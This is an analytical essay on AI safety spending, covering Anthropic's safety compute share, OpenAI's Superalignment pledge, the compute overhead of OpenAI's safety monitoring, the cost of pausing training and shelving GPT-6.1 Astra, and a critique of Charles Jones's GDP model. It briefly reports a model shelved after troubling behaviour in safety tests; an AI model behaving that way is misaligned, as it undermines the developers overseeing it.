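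The other error is harder to reduce, because the 6 percent comes from a single week that may have been unusual. Safety tests probably bunch up before a release, and one large experiment can occupy thousands of chips for a few weeks. Each percentage point equals $170 million to $240 million over the year. If the true average for 2026 were 4 percent, the low estimate would fall to about $690 million, and if it were 8 percent, the high estimate would rise to $1.9 billion. One week of data can't show how much the share varies, so even this wider range is a guess.

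The calculation also assumes that a chip used for research costs as much as one used for customers. That may be wrong for the third quarter, when Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term compute at higher prices, according to Sacra. If most of that went to serving customers, the estimate for safety research is too high. But the estimate also leaves out the classifiers. If they took 4 percent of all compute, as in Larsen and Dean's invented example, they would add $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion, roughly doubling the total.

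Gan is interested in the 73 percent because it bears on who would have to give up compute if Anthropic did more safety research. Anthropic could take chips from customers, who would get less service now, or from capability research, which would delay better models. In Gan's model, slowing research also postpones the time when the main push of development ends and its chips can serve customers. Losing a given number of chips slows research less when research already has a large share of the compute, so taking them from research then does less harm. In the main version of the model, taking chips from research does less harm than taking them from customers if research's share is above 64 percent, whatever happens to the chips afterwards.

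Gan concludes from the 2026 accounts that extra safety compute should come from capability research, because Anthropic already has more demand than it can serve and cutting service to customers further would be costly. The conclusion is plausible but sensitive to its assumptions. If free users and internal use took ten points of the 73 percent attributed to research, research's share would be 63 percent, just below the threshold. The threshold also depends heavily on the assumed value of the service that customers lose.

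### Work that a compute share misses

The largest cost that the 6 percent figure omits is staff. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's staff and other non-compute costs at about $2.9 billion in 2025. If a tenth of that went to safety, it would be $290 million, compared with $246 million for 6 percent of that year's $4.1 billion in research compute. The tenth is an arbitrary assumption, but the comparison shows that salaries could easily be half of what the company spends on safety research, or more if the safety teams are large.

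Anthropic may be able to fill this gap with fairly little effort. To measure how much of its research is now done by AI, it sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into hundreds of categories. Counting the safety tasks among them would give a share based on work done instead of chips used. This measure would be crude too, because a task can take an hour or a month, but it would at least include theorists' work.

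The 6 percent also leaves out safety work done inside capability teams. Training a new model to admit when it doesn't know something, for example, makes it both safer and more useful, and Anthropic's rule for mixed work excludes that compute. Including all such work would overstate safety spending, for the same reasons that apply to instruction training. But excluding it makes companies hard to compare, because a company with a separate safety department would report a higher share than one that spread the same work across all its teams.

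The 6 percent figure also doesn't account for delays. According to the prospectus, Anthropic has held back releases and initially limited who could use new models so that safety measures could keep up.

Finally, safety does not increase in proportion to the compute used for it. Gan assumes that half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, for example because staff learn from watching models in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of the compute used for it. On these assumptions, doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent of all compute would speed up learning by only about a fifth. Nobody has measured these returns, and they surely differ between fields. A company that doubled its share by running the same tests twice as often would learn almost nothing new.

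Anthropic seems to be the only leading developer that has published such a share. OpenAI has given two figures of 20 percent, but one was a pledge for future research and the other is the overhead of monitoring, so neither is comparable. Anthropic described its methods so that others could copy them, though it concedes that a fair comparison would need a common method and independent checks. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to monitoring and auditing their models, but it sets no amount of compute for safety research. In November 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed regular, audited reports of how companies use their compute as a first step towards slowing AI development. Others want to go further and set minimum shares.

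## OpenAI's two figures of 20 percent: a research pledge and the overhead of monitoring

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling future AI systems. In August 2026 it estimated that monitoring its models takes about a fifth as much compute as the work the monitors cover. Neither figure means that OpenAI spends 20 percent of its compute on safety. The pledge was probably worth no more than about $450 million a year, less than 1 percent of what the company expected to spend on compute in 2026. The monitoring could easily cost more, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough to tell.

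### A fifth of the compute secured by July 2023

OpenAI made the pledge when it set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to find ways of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised that over the same four years it would devote to the problem a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date".

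The words "secured to date" limit the pledge to a fixed amount of compute. If a company with 100 chips pledges 20 of them, it has pledged a fifth, but if it has 950 chips two years later, the same 20 are about 2 percent. OpenAI grew about that fast. Its finance chief, Friar (2026), reports in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that its compute, measured by the electrical power it draws, grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025.

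The table below assumes that OpenAI had secured 0.2 gigawatts when it made the pledge. On the generous reading, OpenAI would give alignment a fifth of that capacity (0.04 gigawatts) for all four years. On the stingy reading, it would spread one year's use of that fifth over the four years, an average of 0.01 gigawatts.

| Year | OpenAI's compute | Pledge as a share, generous reading | Pledge as a share, stingy reading |
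|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 2.1% | 0.5% |

The share will keep falling. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a single 10-gigawatt data centre campus (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). Even on the generous reading, the pledge equals 0.4 percent of that campus's capacity.

The base could be larger than 0.2 gigawatts, because "secured" might include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If OpenAI had already secured all the compute it used in 2024, the pledge would still have been only about 6 percent of its compute in 2025. But newer chips do more computing per watt, so a fixed set of 2023 chips provides a smaller share of OpenAI's compute than of its electrical power.

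Dividing OpenAI's compute spending by its gigawatts gives a rough price. In 2024 it spent about $5 billion on research compute and, according to Epoch AI, $1.8 billion on inference (running trained models), or about $11 billion per gigawatt in total. In 2025 it reportedly spent $16 billion, or about $8 billion per gigawatt. At these prices the pledge would cost $340 million to $450 million a year on the generous reading, and a quarter as much on the stingy one.

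### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Sutskever and Leike had just resigned, and the company moved the remaining staff of about 25 to other teams. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller amount in the company's quarterly budget, and OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for more.

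The six spoke anonymously, but Leike said much the same in public: "Sometimes we were struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost his influence when Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. The team published one substantial paper, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

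Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said the company would emphasize testing the models it was developing over theoretical approaches to future ones. More researchers left over the following months. Fortune (2024) named eight, including the co-founder John Schulman.

In a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five US senators then asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold its promise of 20 percent for safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). It gave no current percentage. Altman posted that the commitment was to give at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" to safety efforts across the entire company, NDTV reported.

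Altman's version leaves out "secured to date" from the original, so a reader could take it to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. That would be $10 billion in 2026, more than 20 times the amount under the generous reading of the original. His version also widens the purpose from superintelligence to safety in general. OpenAI said in the 2023 announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, which gives some support to its claim that the compute was never meant for one team. But it also described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT, so the existing work shouldn't count towards the pledge.

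An investigation by The New Yorker found that the team received 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute. That figure is second-hand, from a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which doesn't specify the year. If it was 2024, the team had 0.006 to 0.012 gigawatts. That is well short of the 0.04 gigawatts on the generous reading, but about equal to the 0.01 on the stingy one. OpenAI could therefore argue that it was on schedule, even if everything the team's members told Kahn is true. One of them said that nobody had told the team whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year.

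The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still technically keep the pledge. Even on the generous reading, the whole amount is about a month's use of the compute it had in 2025. There is strong evidence that the team got far less than its members expected, but it is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because it never specified a yearly amount or who would check.

### The overhead of monitoring

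OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the second figure, an estimate that monitoring overhead is roughly 20 percent of "the inference compute being monitored". Inference is a large part of some kinds of training, as well as of serving customers. In reinforcement learning, for example, the developer runs a model many times on a task and rewards the better attempts.

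The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and tests in which the more capable models use tools, along with all tool use by a group of models called Astra. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what share of its total compute this work uses, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). The cost of monitoring depends almost entirely on that share. Over a full year, it would be $1 billion if the monitored work used a tenth of OpenAI's expected $50 billion of compute in 2026, and $3 billion if it used three tenths. The cost for 2026 would be lower because OpenAI was still expanding the system in August.

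Some of the 20 percent overhead existed before August, because OpenAI already monitored the work it considered riskiest. The company also cautions that the overhead varies a lot between kinds of work.

Constantin reported that customers won't pay for the monitoring because OpenAI treats it as part of its internal research. OpenAI instead gets less research out of the same chips, since a cluster that could run 120 training jobs without monitoring can run 100 with it.

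A research budget doesn't have to grow this way. If researchers spend $400 million finding a training method that makes models more honest, OpenAI can use the method on twice as many tasks without paying for the research again, whereas monitoring twice as many tasks costs about twice as much. The average OpenAI researcher uses about $600 worth of AI a day, and some use more than $7,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. At 20 percent, monitoring all of that use would add about $120 a day for the average researcher and $1,400 for the heaviest users.

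The total is likely to rise quickly. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 to expect a compute bill of about $600 billion over the coming years, and by July it projected $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). If monitoring stayed at the same share of the total, its projected cost would have risen by 43 percent in those five months without any change in safety policy. Cheaper monitors or checking fewer tasks could offset some of this increase, though checking fewer tasks would reduce protection.

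### What a week's delay costs

OpenAI also slowed its own work in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company had slowed the release of Astra. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. In late September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The model had been due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

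Almost no dollar figures are public. OpenAI wrote only of "great cost and delays" to its research. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that outside experts estimated OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million of compute to investigate the July security incident that preceded the halt. Their estimate doesn't include the cost of the halt, which was the first time OpenAI had paused part of its development over safety.

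An outsider can still put rough bounds on the cost of a week's halt. The simplest ceiling is the company's total spending that week. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, or about $650 million a week (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). In 2026, compute alone should come to about $960 million a week. The halt must have cost much less, because smaller training runs, other research and customer products all continued. If a tenth of the compute had stood idle, the cost would have been about $96 million a week.

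Another upper limit on the cost assumes that the whole business falls a week behind, so the company pays for one more week of losses before it reaches profit. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), OpenAI is on track to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, or about $865 million a week.

Revenue gives a third ceiling. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025, and Friar said the annual rate had passed $20 billion in 2025. If the rate triples to $60 billion over the next year and all the growth depends on new models, releasing every model a week late would replace a week of revenue at the final rate, $1.15 billion, with a week at the starting rate, $385 million. OpenAI would lose about $770 million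 in revenue.

That is surely too high, since some of the growth would come from serving more people with existing models. If a new model adds 10 percent to annual revenue of $20 billion, a week without it means about $38 million in lost sales. Much of that money would have been spent on running the model. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that OpenAI had $6 billion in revenue while GPT-5 was its main model, from August to December 2025, and spent $4 billion on inference. At the same ratio, a week without the new model would cost about $13 million after subtracting the savings on inference.

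| Assumption | Cost of one week |
|---|---|
| All compute stands idle | $960 million |
| The whole business falls a week behind | $865 million |
| All revenue growth comes a week late, for a year | $770 million |
| A tenth of compute stands idle | $96 million |
| A new model worth a tenth of revenue comes a week late | $38 million, or $13 million after inference |

These amounts shouldn't be added together. Idle chips are costly mainly because they delay the models they would have trained, and lost sales already include much of that loss. The cost could also exceed these ceilings, because a developer that pauses alone may lose customers permanently. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need for such a pause and argued that its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might require one.

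The two-week halt would cost roughly $190 million if it idled a tenth of OpenAI's compute. That may be too high, since OpenAI could use some of the chips for other work. The cost of the run on hold is harder to estimate because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the run's size or how long the hold will last.

Shelving the model cost OpenAI what the model would have earned until a replacement arrived. This excludes the cost of training, because OpenAI had already spent that money when it made the decision, and it can reuse much of the data and experience in the next model. If the replacement took six weeks and the shelved model would have added a tenth to revenue of $20 billion a year, OpenAI gave up about $230 million in sales, or less than $80 million after paying for inference. Both numbers would triple if revenue were three times as high.

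### Whether these costs should count towards a spending target

The argument for counting them is that they are real costs of safety and may do more good than some budgeted spending. A company that holds back a dangerous model for a month has probably protected people better than one that releases it on time and spends the extra revenue repeating old tests. If a spending target doesn't count delay, the second company looks more responsible. It also has a reason to keep releasing models on schedule, because a delay would cost it money without bringing it closer to the target.

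The argument against counting delay as safety spending is that delay pays for no research and its cost is easy to exaggerate. At the highest weekly figure in the table, a two-week pause would cost $1.9 billion, nearly as much as the high estimate for all government and foundation spending on AI safety in 2026. A company could meet a large target by pausing, without doing any safety research. Models are often late for ordinary technical reasons, and outsiders would struggle to tell which delays were for safety. The cost of a delay also rises with the company's revenue and with how badly its models behave, so the developer with the most alarming models could report the most safety spending. For a target set as a share of GDP, sales that move to a competitor are not a national cost.

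Monitoring has a better claim to be included. It uses chips that cost money, auditors could measure it, and it is safety work by almost any definition. But it could crowd out research. Suppose a company has to spend $2 billion a year on safety, and its monitoring bill rises from $1 billion to $1.8 billion because its models are doing more work. It can still meet the target after cutting research from $1 billion to $200 million. Separate minimums for research and monitoring would prevent this. Delay is probably best reported in weeks rather than included in the dollar total, because outsiders can check a release date much more easily than an estimate of lost sales.

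## Charles Jones's estimate: at least 1 percent of GDP a year

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) argues that the United States could justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year, or about $330 billion in 2026. This is the best-known target for AI safety spending. His main calculation puts no value on future generations. He argues that people alive today would want to pay this much just to avoid being killed.

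Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, used Jones's figure in a lecture published as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). But the model behind the figure appears to count ten years of spending as one. With this corrected, the best amount to spend is zero under Jones's main assumptions, and 1 percent of GDP is the right amount only if the chance of extinction within a decade is about 2.6 percent.

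### From Covid to the value of a life

Jones starts with Covid-19, which killed about 1.3 million Americans. He puts the mortality rate at roughly 0.3 percent. The country lost nearly 4 percent of its GDP as people stayed at home and businesses closed. Many AI experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or so is at least 0.3 percent, so Jones suggests that a sacrifice of similar size might be worthwhile.

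Jones concedes that the comparison has many limitations. One is that Covid was short, whereas he wants the AI spending to continue for a decade or more. If 4 percent of one year's GDP was a reasonable price for dealing with a 0.3 percent risk, the proportionate price for a 1 percent risk is about 13 percent of one year's GDP. Spread over ten years, that is 1.3 percent a year, and over twenty, less than 0.7 percent. The Covid comparison therefore fits a target of around 1 percent much better than one of 4 percent.

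It is also unclear whether 4 percent was the right amount, and the paper does not claim that it was. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a later talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) called it "if anything conservative", citing a 2020 paper he wrote with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow. They assumed a mortality rate of 0.44 percent and found that Americans would have given up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether. A cruder calculation supports the same conclusion. Four percent of GDP was about $3,400 per person, or $1.2 trillion. At $10 million per life, spending that much was worthwhile if it prevented about 116,000 deaths, less than a tenth of the number who died, although many of the victims were old and a value based on their remaining years would be lower.

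Even if the Covid sacrifice was well worth it, it is a poor guide to a research budget. In 2020 people knew that staying at home made them less likely to catch the disease, and the lost output was the cost of doing so. Lashkari makes a similar point in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, arguing that the costs of fighting Covid were well defined, while the nature of an investment against AI risk is less clear. A government that gave up 4 percent of GDP for AI safety would first have to work out what to spend it on.

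Jones's other short calculation, which doesn't depend on Covid, starts from the $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a statistical life. At that value, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. GDP per person was about $85,000 when he wrote the paper, so people should be willing to give up more than a year's income, once, to remove the risk. If the danger lies within the next twenty years, they could pay in instalments of $5,000 a year, which Jones rounds to 5 percent of GDP.

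This arithmetic is right, but it gives a ceiling, the most people should pay for a programme that is certain to remove the whole risk. If the programme removes half the risk, the ceiling falls by half, and if it removes none, people should pay nothing. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), his slides for a Stanford reunion, Jones calls the calculation incomplete for this reason but maintains that the intuition is correct. The model is his attempt to add the missing part, the effect of spending on the risk.

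### The model

Jones imagines one person who stands for everybody. This person has an income y and divides it between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. At the end of a period lasting T years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. The chance that it does is δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to make the following sum as large as possible, with c + x = y:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V

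The first term, u(c), is the enjoyment the person gets from consumption now. V is the value of the rest of their life, which they receive only if they survive, and β is slightly below 1 because they care a little less about the future than the present.

The risk depends on spending in this way:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0·exp(−αNx)

Here δ0 is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, called the mitigable risk. If δ0 is 1 percent and φ is a half, spending can remove at most half a percentage point. N is the number of people who each spend x, and α measures how effective the spending is. The exponential term is 1 when there is no spending and shrinks towards zero as spending grows. Each further dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining mitigable risk, so the marginal return keeps falling.

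At the best level of spending, one more dollar must cost exactly as much enjoyment today as it adds in expected future life. In symbols, this first-order condition is

u′(c) = −δ′(x)·β·V

where u′(c) is the enjoyment lost by giving up a dollar of consumption, and −δ′(x) is the amount by which a further dollar lowers the risk.

Jones rearranges the condition to get a quick estimate. If s is the share of income spent on safety, then s/(1 − s) equals the product of the elasticity of risk (the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 percent), the risk itself, and the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. Average consumption was $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones guesses an elasticity of at least 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, which gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent of GDP. In slides from July 2025,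 Jones gets the same 1.8 percent with an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1 percent. The elasticity is ten times higher and the risk ten times lower, which suggests that little is known about either.

The full model uses more numbers. The last column gives the ranges Jones used to simulate his uncertainty, with every value in a range equally likely.

| Parameter | Baseline | Range in simulations |
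|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without spending, δ0 | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could remove, φ | 0.5 | 0–1 |
| Share of the mitigable risk removed by spending one year's GDP, ξ | 0.5 | 0–0.99 |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the risk arrives, T | 10 | 5–20 |
| Curvature of enjoyment, θ | 2 | fixed |
| Discount factor per year | 0.99 | fixed |
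| Weight on future generations | 0 | fixed |

The curvature θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. With θ = 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them, so very large sacrifices are harder to justify.

Jones chooses a value for ξ rather than α because ξ is easier to think about. A ξ of 0.5 means that spending the country's entire GDP on safety for one year would remove half of the mitigable risk. He then sets αN = −T·ln(1 − ξ), which is 6.93 at the baseline. In August 2025, Jones put the same assumption more simply, saying that spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

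Finally, Jones lowers the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million, because an average American of 40 has about 40 years left now but will have only 30 when the risk arrives in ten years. After discounting, the value of a life is about 122 years of consumption instead of 180.

### What the model gives

With income set to 1, the first-order condition becomes

exp(6.93s) = 4.23·(1 − s)²

The 4.23 is 6.93 × 0.5 percent (the mitigable risk) × 122. Both sides of the equation equal about 3.0 when s is 0.158, so the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. That spending would remove two thirds of the mitigable risk and leave a 0.67 percent chance of extinction.

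Other assumptions change this share a lot. It falls to 8.3 percent if the risk is half as large, to 5.9 percent if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, and to 7.2 percent if a year's GDP removes a fifth of the mitigable risk instead of half. It also falls, to 12.5 percent, if spending is more effective than in the baseline, because people then need to spend less to remove most of the danger. The share rises to 29.5 percent when Jones assumes a modest concern for the future, in which people care about one future population the size of today's.

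He then ran the model 10 million times with parameters drawn from the ranges in the table. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs, which is the basis for the headline claim, and zero in 33 percent. If the risk could be anything up to 10 percent, the average rises to 20.7 percent and only 13 percent of the runs give zero.

Optimal spending is above zero but below 1 percent of GDP in only about 2 percent of the runs, because of the shape of the risk function. The first dollar is the most effective, so if it isn't worth spending, no later dollar is. But the returns fall slowly at first, so if the first dollar is clearly worth spending, the next few hundred billion are too.

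By Jones's test, the best amount to spend is zero if the product of ξ, T and what people would pay to remove all the mitigable risk, in years of GDP, is below 1. At the baseline, people would pay 0.6 years of GDP (0.5 percent of about 120), so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and spending is worthwhile. If φ or ξ were five times smaller, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero. The same happens if the risk is only 0.1 percent. By this test, a government should spend nothing on a danger that is tiny or that money can't reduce.

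### Ten years of spending counted as one

In the baseline result, the spending exceeds what the risk reduction is worth. People would pay at most 60 percent of one year's GDP to remove all of the mitigable risk. But spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158 percent of one year's GDP, and it removes only two thirds of that risk.

The cost also exceeds the benefit when both are measured in dollars. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers each person's chance of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. In years of consumption, the measure Jones uses, people give up 1.58 years and gain about 0.4 if a life is worth 122 years of consumption, or 0.6 if it is worth 180.

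The cause appears to be inconsistent time units in the March 2025 version of the paper. One period of the model lasts ten years, and Jones sets income per period to 1, so a share of 15.8 percent means 15.8 percent of ten years' income. He measures the effect of spending on this basis, which is why T appears in the formula for αN, but he measures the value of life in single years. A life worth 122 years of consumption is worth only 12.2 ten-year periods of consumption, yet he enters 122 in the equation. The equation therefore weighs the risk reduction from ten years of spending against the cost of one year.

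Dividing the value of life, 122, by ten reduces the 4.23 to 0.42, which means the first dollar spent on safety buys 42 cents' worth of extra life. The equation then has no solution with positive spending, so the best amount is zero. Assuming that all the spending happens in a single year gives the same result. The value of life can then stay at 122, but one year of spending reduces the risk by only a tenth as much as ten years would, so the product is again 0.42.

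The table applies the same correction to each of the cases that Jones reports, dividing by T in each.

| Case | Jones's best share of GDP | Value bought by the first dollar, corrected | Best share, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | $0.42 | 0 |
| Half the risk (0.5%) | 8.3% | $0.21 | 0 |
| Twice the risk (2%) | 23.2% | $0.85 | 0 |
| A fifth of the risk is mitigable | 5.9% | $0.17 | 0 |
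| Four fifths of the risk is mitigable | 20.8% | $0.68 | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the mitigable risk | 7.2% | $0.14 | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of it | 12.5% | $0.98 | 0 |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | $0.21 | 0 |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | $0.63 | 0 |
| Risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | $0.52 | 0 |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | $0.25 | 0 |
| Some concern for future people | 29.5% | $1.55 | 4.9% |

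Only the last case still justifies any spending. In simulations with parameters drawn from Jones's own ranges, optimal spending would be zero in roughly 85 percent of runs, compared with the 33 percent he reports. On average across those ranges, the first dollar spent would buy about 52 cents' worth of life.

The short calculation that gave 1.8 percent has the same flaw. Dividing its result by ten gives 0.18 percent of GDP, or about $59 billion a year. That is still about 30 times the high estimate of government and foundation spending in 2026, but far below 1 percent of GDP.

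The problem was already in a January 2025 draft, which had the same parameters and results as the March version, and Jones still presented them in August. In the abstract of the published chapter, in a book from the University of Chicago Press, Jones still claims that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified in most scenarios, and now writes that the risk may come in the next "decade or two". The corrected figures above are calculated from the March version and would not apply to a version that measured spending and the value of life over the same length of time.

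This criticism doesn't affect Jones's calculation that people should pay up to $100,000 each to remove a 1 percent risk, because there he does spread the sum over the years. It shows that his baseline assumptions, taken together, are too pessimistic about the value of safety spending to support his conclusion, not that such spending is a waste. Anyone defending 1 percent of GDP with this model has to argue that the risk is higher than 1 percent, that a life lost to extinction is worth more than Jones assumes, or that the money would reduce the risk more than he assumes.

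### How high the risk has to be

The risk appears in the equation only when multiplied by the value of life and the mitigable share, so dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The figure of 15.8 percent of GDP is therefore the best share for a 10 percent chance of extinction, not for the case it was meant to cover. The corrected results below keep the other baseline assumptions unchanged.

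| Chance of extinction within ten years | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 2% | 0 |
| 2.6% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 15.8% |

In the corrected results, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of just under 2.4 percent, and the best amount then rises very steeply. Raising the estimate of the risk from 2 percent to 3 percent raises the best amount from nothing to almost $900 billion a year. The estimate therefore matters much more than it seemed to in the paper, where Jones chose 1 percent because it looked conservative and little depended on the choice.

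Jones's main evidence on the risk is a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, and the average was above 10 percent. Taken at face value, 5 percent would justify spending 8.3 percent of GDP. But the survey asked about a whole century or set no time limit, and its questions covered permanent loss of human control as well as extinction. A 5 percent chance of catastrophe spread evenly over a century is about a 0.5 percent chance in the next decade, which is too low for the corrected model to justify any spending.

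The danger may come early rather than be spread evenly over time. In a paper with the same title as his reunion slides, Jones argues that the large economic gains from AI will arrive slowly, because people must automate nearly every step of a process before output rises sharply. But a malicious user can do enormous damage by breaking just one important link, such as the financial system or the security of a virology laboratory.

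Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions the survey itself, because people are bad at judging small probabilities and the wording of a question affects their answers. He also quotes two critics of the people who ran it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose map of AI safety funders came up earlier, called the survey part of a "well-funded panic campaign". Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, complained more mildly that many of the questions took the perspective of people already worried about extinction. These are reasons to distrust the survey, but they don't give a better estimate. Even if the survey's figure were twice the true risk, the risk would still be above 2.4 percent if the danger were concentrated in the next decade.

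Lashkari suggests handling such uncertainty another way, by planning for the worst estimate one finds plausible. Some people would do this because they dislike not knowing the odds, as well as the danger itself. A government that took this view and couldn't rule out a 5 percent risk would spend as if the risk were 5 percent. Whether it should is debatable, since under the same rule it would spend heavily on every other danger whose odds are unknown.

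### Pricing everyone's death at once

The $10 million figure comes from choices about small, separate risks. Jones applies it to a 1 in 100 risk that everyone shares, so he assumes that extinction is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths.

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who would otherwise have been born, and the last row of the table of cases shows that even a small concern for them is enough to restore a large budget. But people might care less in practice. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) looked for evidence in what governments spend to protect the Earth from asteroids. The comparison is useful because an asteroid, like an AI catastrophe, could kill people in every country, and a country that prevents it can't keep the benefit to itself. Neither is true of staying at home during a pandemic or of safer cars.

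Chevalier put the cost of America's recent asteroid programme at a generous $3 billion, including a 2022 mission in which NASA changed an asteroid's course by hitting it. She guessed that the programme halved the risk of a collision fatal to the United States or a substantial part of it, which lowered the chance over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. For 340 million Americans, that is about 4,100 expected deaths avoided, at around $0.75 million each. If the government valued each of those lives at Jones's $7.5 million, it should have bought much more protection than it did.

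Chevalier's estimate assumes that more protection can be bought at the same price. If the first $3 billion paid for the easiest protection, the low cost per life shows that the programme was a bargain but reveals little about how much Americans would pay. A 2023 survey she cites offers some evidence that they would pay more. In it, 60 percent of American adults gave asteroid defence top priority for NASA, and only 9 percent thought the agency shouldn't do it. Chevalier agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly against AI risk, but she doubts whether a country that spends so little on asteroid defence would ever agree to the amounts he has in mind.

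The model also leaves out foreigners, which matters a great deal for a danger that would kill everyone. On Jones's baseline assumptions, the first $1 billion lowers the risk by about one in ten million. That would save 36 American lives on average, at about $28 million each, well above the $10 million that agencies are willing to pay to save a life. But it would also save about 800 people elsewhere. If the American government valued a foreign life at a twelfth of an American one, the first billion would roughly pay for itself. This may be the best defence of Jones's conclusion, although he doesn't make it. The argument is more moral than selfish, however, and governments rarely spend on moral grounds.

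A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Jones's paper, argued that concern for foreigners favors spending on global health instead. The best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, so someone who cares equally about everyone could do far more good by giving to them than by paying millions of dollars per life for AI safety. The same comparison would rule out most of what rich governments do to protect their own citizens, including road safety, so the objection, though serious for a donor deciding where to give, is weaker for a finance ministry.

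### What the money would buy

Jones has no evidence for the assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the mitigable risk. In the San Francisco talk he called the effect of another billion dollars "a tricky question", and he ended his July 2025 slides by asking what evidence there is on it.

Spending 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $3.3 trillion, or $9,700 for each American. At $10 million per life, the spending pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by about a tenth of a percentage point, for example from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, it would achieve only about a third of that reduction, but a factor of three is small given how little anyone knows.

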